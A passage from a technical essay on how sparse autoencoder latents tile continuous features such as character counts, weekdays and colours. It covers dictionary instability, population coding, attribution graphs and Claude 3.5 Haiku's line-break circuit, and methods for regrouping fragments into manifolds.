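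Interpolation would look much the same as composition. A "blue square" latent midway between perpendicular latents for "blue" and "square" has a similarity of 0.71 with each, and so does a fragment midway between two perpendicular fragments of a curve. A meta-SAE might just as easily split a Wednesday latent into Tuesday and Thursday. Its decompositions are good evidence that latents can be divided, but they don't show whether a particular latent combines two features or covers a point between two values of one feature.

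### Direction and activation

Most of these studies compare latents by their directions. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, by Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), proves that directions and activations can disagree completely. Each half of the proof needs only two latents, which reconstruct the activation exactly.

For the first half, let the activation be zg, where g is a fixed direction and z is a strength that varies. Both latents have the decoder direction g, but one fires only when z is at most 2 and the other only when z is above 2. Their decoder similarity is 1. Their activation similarity, which is

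E[z₁z₂] / √(E[z₁²] E[z₂²])

is 0 because they never fire together. (E stands for the average over inputs, and z₁ and z₂ are the two latents' activations.)

For the second half, let the activation be z(g₁ + g₂), where g₁ and g₂ are perpendicular. One latent writes g₁ and the other g₂, and both fire with strength z. Their decoder similarity is 0 and their activation similarity is 1.

Fragments come close to the first case. Suppose 24 latents divide a circle into separate arcs, and a second dictionary has the same arcs shifted by half an arc. The nearest latents are then 7.5° apart, with a decoder similarity of 0.99, but each pair shares only half its arc and has an activation similarity of about 0.5. Comparing directions alone would therefore hide the shift almost entirely. Two latents that span a plane and fire together are closer to the second case.

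Suvorikova and colleagues instead compare activations with optimal transport. Each latent gets a weight equal to its share of the dictionary's energy, meaning its mean squared activation. The cost of moving weight from one latent to another is

2 × (1 − activation similarity)

and the plan minimises the total cost plus a small penalty that favours spreading the weight out. A latent can send its weight to several others, which a one-to-one matching doesn't allow. In their idealised model of splitting, where several latents replace one and never fire together, each replacement receives exactly its share of the original's energy. For the shifted circle, each latent would send about half its weight to each of two neighbours.

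The match can also be lopsided. In two small dictionaries for a model trained on children's stories, 98.75% of the weight of a latent that fires on "mom", "dad" and "my" went to a latent with the same top words in the other dictionary. This weight made up only 54.76% of the second latent's total, so the second latent also covers activity that the first does not. In six comparisons on larger dictionaries, the weakest latents, which together hold 10% of the energy, accounted for 28–40% of the total cost. Suvorikova and colleagues didn't test the method on known manifolds. Wrapped text would be a good first test, since if two dictionaries divide the character count at different points, a latent's weight should be split between latents for neighbouring ranges.

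### How much of the instability is tiling?

Nobody has measured the share of unmatched latents that are fragments, but several results suggest that it is small.

Most shifted tilings would still count as matches at the usual similarity threshold of 0.7. With four latents evenly spaced on a flat circle, every direction on the circle is within 45° of one of them, a similarity of at least 0.71. Even on a six-dimensional sphere, 100 latents pointing in random directions would give 93% of new directions a match above 0.7. Finer tilings match even more easily, but Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries. Coarse tilings of surfaces could fail to match, because a direction midway between three perpendicular latents has a similarity of only 0.58 with each. Fragments that also carry part of another feature could fail to match too.

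Two dictionaries might also use different numbers of latents for the same curve. One-to-one matching would leave the extra latents unmatched, but letting several latents share a nearest neighbour would match them. Paulo and Belrose tried both methods and got almost the same overlap, so extra latents can't account for much of the difference between dictionaries.

The unmatched latents don't look much like shifted fragments either. If they were, each one's nearest counterpart should cover a neighbouring range of the same variable, but Paulo and Belrose found that the two are usually unrelated in meaning. In Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 dictionaries, the unstable latents are mostly rare and tend to respond to surface patterns such as substrings and punctuation. Automatic descriptions can be misleading, though, as they could be for the final-digit latents that respond to years.

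The effect of architecture supports the same conclusion. An L1 penalty favours tiling, yet fewer than 1% of the latents in Gerasimov and colleagues' L1 dictionaries were unstable. But these dictionaries reconstructed the activations less well than most of the TopK ones, so they may have left out the structure that the TopK dictionaries represent differently in each training run.

Gerasimov and colleagues also provide the best evidence for a geometric cause. They found that individual unstable latents rarely reappear, but the main directions these latents span in one dictionary also describe the unstable latents in others. To show how this could happen, the researchers built artificial data in 32 dimensions with 80 features in general directions and 20 in a shared plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 reliably, while latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Paulo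 and Belrose had similarly suggested that autoencoders trained with different seeds might learn different ways of "linearizing" a nonlinear feature.

However, the subspace in GPT-2 is very large. By Gerasimov and colleagues' measure, the unstable latents fill about 60% of the 768 available dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable ones. A subspace of that size has room for hundreds of unrelated features, so sharing it isn't evidence of any particular curve. Part of the gap between the two percentages could also arise because there are about five times as many stable latents, and a larger set of directions tends to fill a space more evenly. Gerasimov and colleagues say that their results don't prove that every unstable latent arises this way.

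Tiling therefore probably explains only a minor part of the instability measured in these studies. But a dictionary that passes their tests could still have arbitrary boundaries, because shifted fragments count as matches. Researchers could check this by training dictionaries from many seeds on the same activations and comparing tuning curves for a variable with ends, such as character count, and one without, such as hue. If the symmetry argument is right, the boundaries should vary more for hue, provided the colours in the training data are spread fairly evenly around the circle.

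## Can the latents be read as tuning curves?

If the boundaries between fragments are partly arbitrary, a group of fragments may be easier to interpret than its members. Neuroscientists have long interpreted neurons in groups. Many neurons respond to a broad range of some variable, such as an animal's location or the angle of an edge, and the pattern of activity across many of them, called a population code, specifies the value. Gurnee and colleagues and Bhalla and colleagues both compare latents to such neurons. The comparison helps with interpreting fragments, but it does little to explain why each fragment covers the range it does.

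### Coarse coding

Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, considered units that each switch on when a value falls inside that unit's zone. They measured a code's accuracy by how often the set of active units changes as the value moves a fixed distance. Each change happens at the edge of a zone, so a code is more accurate if the value crosses more edges over that distance.

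If n units each have a small zone and the zones don't overlap, accuracy in a space of k dimensions grows only as n^(1/k). If the zones overlap and have radius r, it grows as

n r^(k−1)

Larger zones make the code more accurate in two or more dimensions, because a moving point crosses the edges of more of them. In six dimensions, doubling the radius makes the code 32 times as accurate. Hinton et al. call the use of large zones coarse coding.

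A character count has one coordinate, so k = 1 and the formula doesn't depend on the radius. Ten ranges have 20 edges however wide they are, so ten on-off latents could divide 150 counts into about 20 stretches of seven or eight characters each.

Finer readings have to come from how strongly the latents fire. Suppose latent A peaks at 40 characters and latent B at 60, and each falls in a straight line to zero 20 characters from its peak. For a count c between the peaks and an overall strength s, the activations are

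z_A = s(60 − c)/20 and z_B = s(c − 40)/20

The two activations add up to s, so

c = 40 + 20 z_B/(z_A + z_B)

If z_A is 1.8 and z_B is 0.6, the count is 45 and the strength is 2.4. Latent A alone wouldn't determine either value, since its activation would also be 1.8 at a count of 42 with strength 2. Even if we knew the strength, we couldn't tell 45 from 35 from A alone, because its curve is symmetric around its peak. The estimate from both latents is also fairly robust, since raising z_B by 0.1 moves the estimated count by only 0.6 characters.

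The formula is exact only for straight-sided curves. For other shapes, a researcher can measure the tuning curves and find the count whose expected activations best match the observed ones. Gurnee and colleagues interpret the activation itself similarly, taking the nearest point on the count manifold as Haiku's estimate of the count and the size of the activation's projection onto the count subspace as its confidence.

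In practice, the active latents indicate the count less precisely. Haiku's latents for roughly 35–55 and 45–65 characters were both active on a token whose count was 42, although their ranges overlap only from about 45 to 55.

Coarse coding works badly when several values are present at once. Hinton and colleagues give the example of one group of units that encodes a dot's horizontal position and another that encodes its vertical position. Two dots activate two units in each group, but the active units don't show which horizontal position goes with which vertical one. Llama's year latents would have the same problem if one activation had to represent both 1987 and 1992. The latents for the 1980s, the 1990s and the final digits 7 and 2 would all be active, which would fit 1982 and 1997 just as well.

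Coarse coding is also useful only if neighbouring values should have similar effects, as is mostly true of positions in a line. But sums of 94 and 95 require different last digits, which may be why Haiku has digit latents as well as broad ones for addition.

### Narrow or wide?

Neurons have graded, noisy responses, which changes the calculation. Assume that the noise in each neuron is independent and that tuning curves have width w. The slope of a curve is proportional to 1/w, so each responding neuron provides information about a coordinate in proportion to 1/w². The number of responding neurons is proportional to w^k. The total information therefore varies as

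w^(k−2)

On this calculation, narrow tuning is better for one coordinate, width makes no difference for two, and wide tuning is better for three or more. But *Narrow vs Wide Tuning Curves* (Pouget, Denève and colleagues, 1999) concludes that neither is better in general, because the better width depends on how noise is correlated across neurons.

Latents share all their noise, because the encoder computes them from the same activation x and adds no noise of its own. If x contains an error η, the latents' values before the threshold change by Eη. When Haiku miscounts by five characters, neighbouring latents shift together to the pattern for the wrong count, and averaging over latents can't correct the error. Extra neurons can improve a brain's estimate if their noise is partly independent, but extra latents can't add information that x lacks. Arguments about accuracy therefore explain little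 about why latents have the widths they do. The sparsity penalty, the size of the dictionary and the form of the encoder are better explanations.

Research on neurons also suggests caution about how latents are labeled. Yarrow and Seriès (2015) note in *The influence of population size, noise strength and behavioral task* that a neuron that fires strongly at a value, or whose tuning curve is steep there, doesn't necessarily represent that value well. Researchers usually label a latent from the examples that activate it most, which lie near its peak. A smooth curve is flat at its peak, so the activations on these examples barely distinguish nearby values. With cosine tuning, moving 10° from the peak lowers the activation by only 1.5%, while moving from 60° to 70° lowers it by 16% of the peak value.

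### Tiling without reconstruction

Localised tuning can arise from an objective quite unlike an autoencoder's. Sengupta, Pehlevan and colleagues showed this in 2018 for networks that preserve similarities between inputs, a result that Pehlevan and Chklovskii (2019) review in *Neuroscience-inspired online unsupervised learning algorithms*. The network turns each input x_t into a vector of outputs y_t, which has no negative entries and a length of at most one. Training minimises

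Σ (α − x_t · x_t′)(y_t · y_t′)

where the sum runs over all pairs of inputs and α is a similarity threshold. If two inputs have a similarity above α, the loss falls as their outputs become more alike. If their similarity is below α, the loss is lowest when the product of their outputs is zero.

In *A Neural Network for Semi-Supervised Learning on Manifolds*, Genkin, Sengupta and Chklovskii (2019) explain why this makes tuning local. Two non-negative outputs have an inner product of zero only if no unit is active in both, so dissimilar inputs must activate entirely different units. Similar inputs share units, so neighbouring ranges overlap.

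For a circle and an unlimited number of units, the best tuning curves are truncated cosines, which are the tops of cosine waves with everything below a certain level set to zero. Sengupta and colleagues found similar solutions for a sphere and for rotations in three dimensions. In *A Spiking Neural Network with Local Learning Rules* (2019), Pehlevan trained a network of this kind, with 100 output units, on 71 photographs of a shoe turned in steps of 5°. Each unit learned to respond near particular angles, and together the units covered the whole rotation. In *Flexible Online Representation Learning Based on Similarity Matching* (2026), Sridharan, Bahroun and Sengupta used a related objective on points from a ring and obtained tiling even when the points were unevenly spread. On small image patches, their method learned edge detectors instead.

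This objective differs from an autoencoder's mainly in having no decoder and no reconstruction error. The four-latent code for a flat circle reconstructs every point exactly, but points at 10° and 80° activate the same two latents, and the dot product of their codes is cos 70°, or 0.34. With α = 0.8, that overlap raises the similarity loss. The similarity objective therefore penalizes broad tuning directly, while an autoencoder does so only through its sparsity penalty.

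Adding units also has different effects under the two objectives. In the similarity objective, α sets the width of the ranges, so extra units only add overlap. In an autoencoder's ideal L1 code, extra latents make every range narrower. The stable ranges of Haiku's count latents look more like the fixed-width ranges of the similarity objective, but neither objective predicts that the number of latents would be stable too.

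The truncated cosines themselves are weak evidence of a common cause, since any ReLU latent has this tuning on a flat circle.

### Place cells and curve detectors

The resemblance to real neurons goes beyond the shape of single curves. Gurnee and colleagues compare Haiku's count latents to place cells, and its latents for the approaching end of a line to boundary cells, which fire when an animal is at a certain distance from a wall. Biological perception of numbers often shows the same widening as the count latents' ranges.

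The widening doesn't seem to come only from the dictionary. The probes that Gurnee and colleagues trained for individual counts, which don't use a dictionary, also respond more broadly at higher counts. The way Haiku counts may be one cause. Its attention heads roughly multiply the number of tokens by an average length of four characters and then correct for longer or shorter tokens, so errors could build up as the line gets longer.

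Biology also has compact codes. Crickets sense wind direction with four neurons whose preferred directions are about 90° apart, and each neuron's response follows a cosine cut off at zero. This is the same as the four-latent code for a circle. The visual cortex instead has many neurons whose preferred orientations cover the possible orientations of an edge. Since a population code can resemble either capture or tiling, the analogy gives no reason to expect one over the other.

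The closest comparison in artificial networks is with curve detectors in the image classifier Inception-v1. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) describes ten neurons in one layer that each respond most strongly to curves of one orientation and less as the curve turns away from it. These neurons fire at only about 10% of positions in an image. The network's training rewarded only correct classification, so a family of tuned units can develop without an autoencoder.

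Cammarata and colleagues write that the ten neurons together span all orientations, but Gorton (2024) found gaps in their coverage. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, she trained a sparse autoencoder on the part of the layer where the curve detectors are concentrated, then tested the latents on artificial curves of many orientations and radii. Some latents closely matched the known neurons, and others responded to orientations that none of those neurons covered.

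The network may have already represented the missing orientations, using combinations of neurons that are hard to interpret individually. Or the autoencoder may have placed extra latents between existing detectors, as it would on any circle. Checking which neurons contribute most to each new latent would help distinguish these explanations. If the second is right, those neurons should mostly be the detectors on either side of the gap.

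Gorton also gives an example of tuning that depends on the L1 penalty. One neuron responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder divided it mainly into one latent for each orientation and a third that still responded to both. In autoencoders with a stronger penalty, the third latent's maximum activation was lower and the maximum activations of the other two were higher. The network was the same each time, so the differences came from the autoencoders.

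### What the network reads

The main limit of the analogy is that other cells in the brain receive a neuron's signals, while later layers of the network receive the activation vector x rather than the dictionary's latents. An attention head multiplies x by its own matrices, so it can use any direction in Haiku's six-dimensional count subspace without first dividing the count into ten ranges. The analogy is better for latents that copy a single MLP neuron, as several position latents in Gemma 3 4B do.

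Some of Haiku's own components are also tuned. Several attention heads respond to the number of characters remaining, and each peaks at a different distance from the end of the line. The output of one head varies most at 0–10 and 15–20 characters, another at 10–20, and a third at 5–15. The first head alone would give similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters remaining, but the sum of all three separates them. Together, the heads form a population code that the network itself computes. But the units of this code are heads rather than latents, so it doesn't show that later layers use the ranges of the count latents.

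A more direct test than replacing one count with another would be to move an activation along the count curve in small, equal steps and measure how much the output changes at each step. If later layers depend on the latents' ranges, the changes should be unusually large or small where a latent switches on or off. As a control, researchers could construct a second set of ranges, shifted by half a spacing, that reconstructs the curve about as well. The real edges should predict the changes better than the shifted ones. Later neurons that respond only within one latent's range would also be good evidence. Ablating a single latent would not be enough, since removing any short stretch of the curve should disrupt the counts in it.

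### Reading the group

Even if the network never uses the ranges, a researcher can use the latents to measure the character count. They can replace ten vague labels about line position with one variable, a table of tuning curves, and an estimate of the count on each token. The table also lets them spot inconsistencies that separate labels don't reveal. If the latents for 20 and 120 characters fire together while those in between are inactive, the activation probably doesn't represent a single count, or the latents also respond to something else.

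The latents' decoder directions may be more useful than their activations for recovering a manifold. Bhalla and colleagues took the three most important latents for weekdays and for colours, and compared several ways of recovering each manifold from them. Projecting the network's own activations onto the space that the three decoder directions span worked better than using the latents' three activations as coordinates. A few latents can therefore be enough to locate a manifold, even if their activations distort it.

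## What does tiling do to circuit analysis?

Attribution graphs, the main tool of circuit analysis, treat every active latent as a separate step in the computation, so a single variable, such as a character count, can appear as several steps. Someone who knows that ten latents belong together can turn them back into the count, but researchers usually start circuit analysis without that knowledge.

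### Building an attribution graph

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) run the model on one prompt and replace each MLP layer's output with a transcoder's reconstruction plus an error term that makes up the difference. They then freeze the model's normalization factors and its attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier one. With these fixed, each latent's value before its threshold is a sum of contributions from earlier parts of the model.

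Each node in the graph is a latent active at one token position, a token of the prompt, an error term or a possible output token. The edge from a source latent s to a target latent t has the weight

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

where a_s is the source's activation. The factor w(s→t) measures how strongly the source's decoder direction feeds the target's encoder, after passing through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads.

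These graphs are large. The biggest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has about 235 active latents per token, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues therefore rank the nodes by their influence on the output, counting indirect paths, and keep the top nodes that together account for about 80% of the total influence. This cuts the number of nodes about tenfold, but hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges often remain.

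### One variable, several nodes

In the earlier prompt where "aluminum" does not fit on the line, two count latents are active on the last word and others on the word before it. Each can have an edge to every later latent that depends on the count. If m fragments of one variable affect n fragments of another, it can take mn edges to represent one dependence in the graph.

Pruning can also hide a tiled variable. Because it ranks each node separately, it might keep a single node with 3% of the influence but remove three fragments with 1% each.

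The nodes also change from prompt to prompt. At 100 characters into a line, a different set of count latents is active, so the graphs for two lines could represent the same mechanism without sharing a count node. Other kinds of feature splitting have this effect too. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no latent active on all twelve. Individual latents were also less general in larger transcoders. This makes it hard to tell whether a mechanism found on one prompt also operates on others.

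### The line-break circuit in latents

In the "aluminum" prompt, eight characters are left on the line, but the space, the word and the full stop need ten. Gurnee and colleagues traced the resulting line break through several families of latents. Token-length latents contribute to the count latents and the line-width latents, which together excite boundary latents that fire as the line approaches its limit. A boundary latent and a latent that promotes "aluminum" then excite a late latent that fires when the next word would overrun the line. This late latent influences the output more than any other in the graph, making a line break more likely and "aluminum" less likely.

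An ordinary attribution graph can't fully explain how the count and the width excite the boundary latents, because it holds attention fixed. The comparison between the count and the width determines how strongly an attention head attends to the previous line break. Gurnee and colleagues therefore also attributed the attention itself to pairs of latents, one at the current word and one at the line break. The top latent at the current word represented a position 35–50 characters into the line, and the top latent at the line break represented a previous line of 40–60 characters. Ameisen and colleagues had warned that working with pairs makes the complexity grow quadratically, and tiling increases the number of latents to pair up.

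### The same circuit in geometry

An attention head scores an earlier token by comparing its activation with the current token's through a fixed matrix M. Let c(i) be the point on the count curve for i characters and w(k) the point on the width curve for a line of k characters. Their contribution to the score is

c(i)ᵀ M w(k)

Gurnee and colleagues found "boundary heads", attention heads whose matrices twist these largely separate curves so that count i lines up with a width slightly greater than i. A boundary head attends most to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full.

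A simplified version shows why one matrix works for every line width. Suppose that both curves are circles and that a count or width of n sits at angle ωn. If M rotates the count circle by ωε, the score becomes

cos(ω(k − i − ε))

The score is highest when k − i = ε, so the head responds to the number of characters remaining, regardless of the width. If the model stored both quantities on straight lines, M could only multiply them, and the score would keep rising with the count instead of peaking at a particular distance from the limit.

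A single circle distinguishes poorly between nearby character counts. If it turns once every 200 characters, the score is still at 95% of its peak when the line is ten characters away from the target. Averaging it with two more circles that turn two and three times as fast lowers this to 78%. The matrix can rotate each circle by its own angle, so it can still shift the combined curve, which spans six dimensions, along itself. Most strongly twisting curves can't be shifted this way, but Haiku's can. Gurnee and colleagues approximated the count curve with such periodic components, which explained at most 10% less variance than the same number of principal components.

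Haiku usually has about three boundary heads in a layer, each with its own offset, so they peak at different distances from the end of the line. Each head's output moves along nearly a straight line as the limit approaches, but their sum traces a curve in two dimensions with the values evenly spaced. After finding one boundary head, the researchers correctly predicted they would find others, because a single head could not produce enough curvature.

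The final decision has a simple geometry too. About 90% of the way through the model, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next token lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces. Suppose that i characters remaining contribute i·u to the activation and a next token of length j contributes j·v, where u and v are perpendicular and have length one. Then

(v − u) · (iu + jv) = j − i

which is positive exactly when the token is too long. A flat plane can therefore separate the cases where the line should break from those where it should not.

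Gurnee and colleagues fitted such a plane to averaged activations and tested it on real text. It had an AUC of 0.91, meaning that a randomly chosen token followed by a line break scored higher than a randomly chosen token without one 91% of the time. Some errors arise because Haiku can't always predict the next word. The plane is probably only part of the mechanism, since it doesn't explain how Haiku handles words made of several tokens.

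The researchers also used what they had learned about the attention heads to make the circuit fail. Some heads that help track line length normally attend from one line break to the previous one, but in records of code changes they attend to the string "@@". Inserting "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt drew attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the prediction of the next one. Most of the 180 two-character strings tested lowered the line break's probability only moderately. The few that lowered it sharply were mostly related to code or used as separators, and strings that drew away more of the heads' attention also lowered the probability more.

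### The complexity tax

Both descriptions of a boundary head come from the same matrix. If the count activation is a sum of latents with activations z_a and decoder directions d_a, and the width activation is a sum with activations y_b and directions e_b, the score is

Σ z_a y_b (d_aᵀ M e_b)

over all pairs a and b. The numbers in brackets form a table of pairwise interactions. With ten latents for the count and ten for the width, the table has 100 entries per head, or 300 for three heads. The matrix needs only 36 numbers if each curve spans six dimensions. Doubling the latents in both families would quadruple the table without changing the matrix.

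Most of the simplification comes from knowing the order of the latents. If a researcher sorts both families by their ranges, the largest entries should form a diagonal band, shifted slightly to one side. The size of that shift approximately summarises the whole table. It isn't exact because the latents' ranges widen along the line. Without the order, the table looks like 100 unrelated entries. A single attribution graph is even less informative, since it contains only the few entries for latents active on that prompt.

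Gurnee and colleagues call this extra burden a "complexity tax." The latents can describe the computation correctly, but they break it into many pieces and interactions that a geometric description would combine.

The researchers nevertheless defend starting with latents. They first tried to understand line breaking using only probes and interventions, and made little progress. They did not know that the model represented line width separately from character count, and trained probes for a mixture of line width and token position. They also did not expect line width to appear only on line-break tokens, and looked for each quantity along a single straight direction. The latents in the attribution graph showed them which variables to look for and where. Several count latents were often active at once with different strengths, which made the researchers suspect that the count lay on a curve.

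This is good evidence that latents helped with discovery, but it comes from one team and one task. Better probes might have found the same variables. Once researchers know what to look for, they can find the curve without a dictionary. Sinii and Balagansky of T-Tech did this in open models, using probes and PCA before they examined any latents. But geometric analysis takes a lot of researcher time, and it works best when the variable is easy to measure, as a character count is. Gurnee and colleagues relied entirely on latents for the parts of the circuit that predict the word "aluminum".

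### Labels that miss the variable

Tiling also affects how researchers label nodes. To label a latent automatically, they usually give a language model a few text excerpts on which the latent fires strongly and ask for a description. For a count latent, these excerpts contain unrelated words at similar distances from a line break, but the distance isn't stated. This may be why the automatic descriptions of position latents in open models often sounded plausible but left out position. Bhalla and colleagues warn more generally that examining fragments in isolation can suggest a meaning that isn't there.

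People make similar mistakes when they interpret latents. Haiku has a family of latents that fire after a line break and indicate how much space was left on the previous line. This helps the model predict the next word, because a word short enough to fit would have gone on that line. Gurnee and colleagues note that someone skimming examples might dismiss all of these as "newline" latents. Ameisen and colleagues at first thought a latent represented sums ending in 5, when it actually represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They corrected the mistake with an operand plot, but most concepts can't be plotted so completely.

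### Steering with one latent

Researchers often test a latent's role by changing its activation and observing the output. This can mislead when the latent is a fragment. In the earlier example, two latents that peak at 40 and 60 characters have activations of 1.8 and 0.6, which together indicate a count of 45. Setting the first to zero leaves a weaker signal that indicates 60, rather than removing the count.

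Adding a latent causes a different problem because it can move the activation off the manifold. Suppose an activation lies on a unit circle and a researcher adds a latent whose direction is 90° further round. At strength 1, the activation rotates only 45° and becomes 1.41 times too long. At strength 5, it rotates 79° and becomes about five times too long. To reach the intended point, the researcher must also subtract the old position.

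Bhalla and colleagues suggest that steering with single latents is often weak or unreliable because it pushes activations off the manifold instead of along it. Moving between average activations, as in their temperature experiment, avoids relying on one latent. But single latents could also steer badly for other reasons, such as poor reconstruction. Comparing the two methods on the character count, with changes of equal size, would help separate these causes.

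Reversing the sign of latents' activations can have unpredictable effects. Ameisen and colleagues did this to the latents for a final digit of 6 in 36 + 59, and Haiku answered 98, as though it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. When they did the same to the latents for the final digit 9, Haiku answered 91, which has no such simple explanation. In both cases the model switched to another last digit instead of becoming uncertain about it.

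### Merging nodes into supernodes

To make attribution graphs readable, Ameisen and colleagues combine related nodes by hand into supernodes. In one prompt, a research model smaller than Haiku completes the acronym of a name that includes the word "Digital". Three latents respond to that word in different contexts, but the acronym depends only on its first letter, so the researchers treat the three as one node. Depending on the mechanism they want to explain, they group latents that respond to similar text, have similar effects on the output or have similar edges in the graph. They tried clustering latents automatically by decoder direction or by edges, but neither method worked for every mechanism.

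A supernode can group the character-count latents that are active on one prompt. But a label such as "35 to 65 characters" discards the ratio between their activations, which gives the count more precisely. A prompt with a longer line would also need a new supernode with different latents. Grouping adds to the work of annotating a full graph by hand, which can take one to two hours.

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, automate the process with a language model that describes each latent and then groups the descriptions. This costs about 5 cents for a graph of 40 to 80 nodes. They tested the method on 100 prompts such as "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", for which Gemma 2 2B has to identify Texas before it can answer Austin. It found a supernode for the intermediate state or country in 97 of the prompts.

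The method worked much less well on about 200 addition prompts. Only 12 of 1,885 supernodes had names that described a step of arithmetic, while 65% just named tokens in the prompt. Yet the labels scored well on the usual tests. A language model given a supernode's description and ten latents picked the latent that belonged to the supernode 87% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. A group of latents can therefore be coherent and easy to recognise without showing what the model computes.

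However, the comparison with Haiku's addition circuit isn't entirely fair. In the two examples Patel and colleagues show, Gemma is predicting the first digit of the sum, so it has less need for latents that compute the last digit. It should still need an estimate of the sum's size, but no supernode in those examples represents one.

Grouping latents by description is also likely to fail for line position, because the descriptions often omit it. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) names many latents after the meaningful token on which they fire most strongly. This method has a related weakness, because a count latent fires on whatever word falls within its range.

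In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by grouping nodes before describing them. For each node, they measure which prompt tokens contribute to its activation and which outputs it promotes, then cluster nodes that are similar in both respects across many prompts. Their nodes are individual MLP neurons, but the method also works with latents. On the Dallas prompt, ablating the cluster for Dallas and Texas lowered the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7%.

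This method could still have difficulty grouping the latents that tile a variable. It gives two nodes a similarity of zero if they never appear in the same graph, and latents for the start and end of a long line usually wouldn't. Only a chain of overlapping neighbours would connect them. The method also separates nodes with opposite effects on the output, so it might split the count latents between those that favour a line break and those that don't. Wrapped text with many line widths would be a good test, because the correct grouping is known.

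## Can the fragments be regrouped or avoided?

Researchers could avoid much of this grouping by hand if they knew in advance which latents belong to the same manifold. They can search a trained dictionary for such groups, or train a dictionary whose basic unit is a small subspace instead of a single direction. Both approaches work fairly well on synthetic data, but there is less evidence from real models, especially language models.

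### Directions or firing patterns

Engels and colleagues found their weekday, month and year circles by clustering latents with similar decoder directions. This works when many latents tile a circle finely, because neighbouring latents are nearly parallel. It fails for the compact code with latents along u, −u, v and −v, because the similarity between any two of them is 0 or −1. It would probably also separate Llama's final-digit latents from its decade latents, since the two kinds may lie on different circles, even though a year can activate one of each.

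Bhalla and colleagues argue that firing patterns are a better guide than directions for regrouping latents. They took the three most important latents for each of weekdays, colours and temperature in Llama 3.1 8B, and compared every pair of the nine on five measures. The measures that separated the three groups most cleanly were the probability that one latent fires given that another does, and the coupling between them in an Ising model. Decoder similarity and the correlation between activations did not separate the groups.

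The test used only nine latents, and the choice of latents may have biased it against decoder similarity. If the researchers picked them greedily, as they do elsewhere in the paper, the latents would tend to point in different directions.

### Fitting an Ising model

Counting how often two latents fire together has problems of its own. A latent that is active on most tokens fires together with everything, and two latents may coincide only because the topic of the text activates both. The Ising model, which comes from the physics of magnets, corrects for some of this. Bhalla and colleagues set sᵢ to 1 if latent i is active and to −1 if it is not, and then fit

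p(s) ∝ exp(Σ hᵢsᵢ + Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ)

where the second sum runs over all pairs. The number hᵢ accounts for how often latent i fires overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if two latents fire together more than everything else in the model would predict, and negative if they tend to exclude each other. It is zero if they are independent once the state of every other latent is known.

Calculating p(s) exactly would require a sum over every possible pattern of active latents. The researchers avoid this by predicting each latent from all the others. In the model, the log-odds that latent i is active are

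2(hᵢ + Σ Jᵢⱼsⱼ)

so the fit amounts to a set of linked logistic regressions. A standard algorithm for finding communities in networks then groups latents with strong couplings of either sign. Finally, the researchers apply PCA to each group's activations and look for a sharp drop in variance after the first few components, which would suggest a low-dimensional manifold.

The signs of the couplings help identify the regime. Bhalla and colleagues average the signs over all pairs in a group, counting +1 for a positive coupling and −1 for a negative one. An average close to 1 in a small group indicates capture, and one close to −1 in a large group indicates shattering. A large group with an average near zero indicates dilution, where latents for the same region fire together and latents for distant regions do not.

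These categories are harder to tell apart when latents can't be negative. In the four-latent code for a circle, u and −u never fire together, and neither do v and −v. The other four pairs should have positive couplings. The average is then 0.33, well below 1, even though this is the most compact code possible with non-negative latents along two axes.

Mutual exclusion is also hard to detect between rare latents. If two unrelated latents each fire on one token in 10,000, they fire together on one token in 100 million. In a sample of ten million tokens, they would probably never fire together, so they would look the same as two fragments that exclude each other. The exclusion would be easier to see if another latent fired on the whole manifold, but by Dorrell's result an optimal dictionary doesn't contain one. In practice, therefore, overlaps between neighbouring fragments probably hold most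 groups together.

### Groups in Llama

On their synthetic benchmark, Bhalla and colleagues recovered the shapes of all eight types of manifold by decoding the groups of latents they had found. They then applied the method to a BatchTopK autoencoder for Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32,768 latents and therefore about 537 million possible pairs. The method found separate groups for temperature, colours and political bias. It also found a group for a manifold the researchers had not known about, which represents uncertainty in scientific text, such as the degree of measurement error.

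This shows that the method can find manifolds without being given a list of variables to look for. But the researchers name only three of their nine known manifolds as recovered, and give no overall success rate. They also report no intervention on the uncertainty manifold, so it is unclear whether Llama uses it.

Bhalla and colleagues call recovery after training "possible but unreliable". Latents that respond to several things obscure the firing patterns, and the groups can be no better than the tiling they come from. Capture and shattering produce well-defined groups, but dilution, the regime in which Bhalla and colleagues place real dictionaries, does not. The Ising model removes only indirect associations, so if two separate concepts often occur together, their latents can be strongly coupled without sharing a manifold.

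Jerpelea and Ananthram, however, mention in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* that they tried several such methods, including Ising-style couplings, on autoencoders for vision models without much success. Goodfire, where most of Bhalla's co-authors work, doesn't consider regrouping the most efficient approach and has been developing new architectures instead.

### A dictionary of blocks

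One of these architectures is the block-sparse featurizer of Fel and colleagues. It divides the latents into blocks of b directions each and reconstructs an activation as

x̂ = D₁z₁ + D₂z₂ + D₃z₃ + …

where D_g contains the directions of block g and z_g its b activations. For each input, the featurizer keeps the k blocks with the largest norms ‖z_g‖ and sets the others to zero. All the latents in an active block can contribute, and their activations can be negative, so a block can reach its whole subspace instead of only a cone.

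A block with the directions u and v can represent the whole weekday circle, with

z_g = (r cos θ, r sin θ)

The norm of z_g is the strength r, and its angle gives the day. Rotating the two directions within their plane changes neither the norm nor the reconstruction, so it doesn't matter which axes training finds. One active block reconstructs every point exactly, at any strength. A second block for the same circle would not lower the loss, so the sparsity penalty no longer favours narrow latents.

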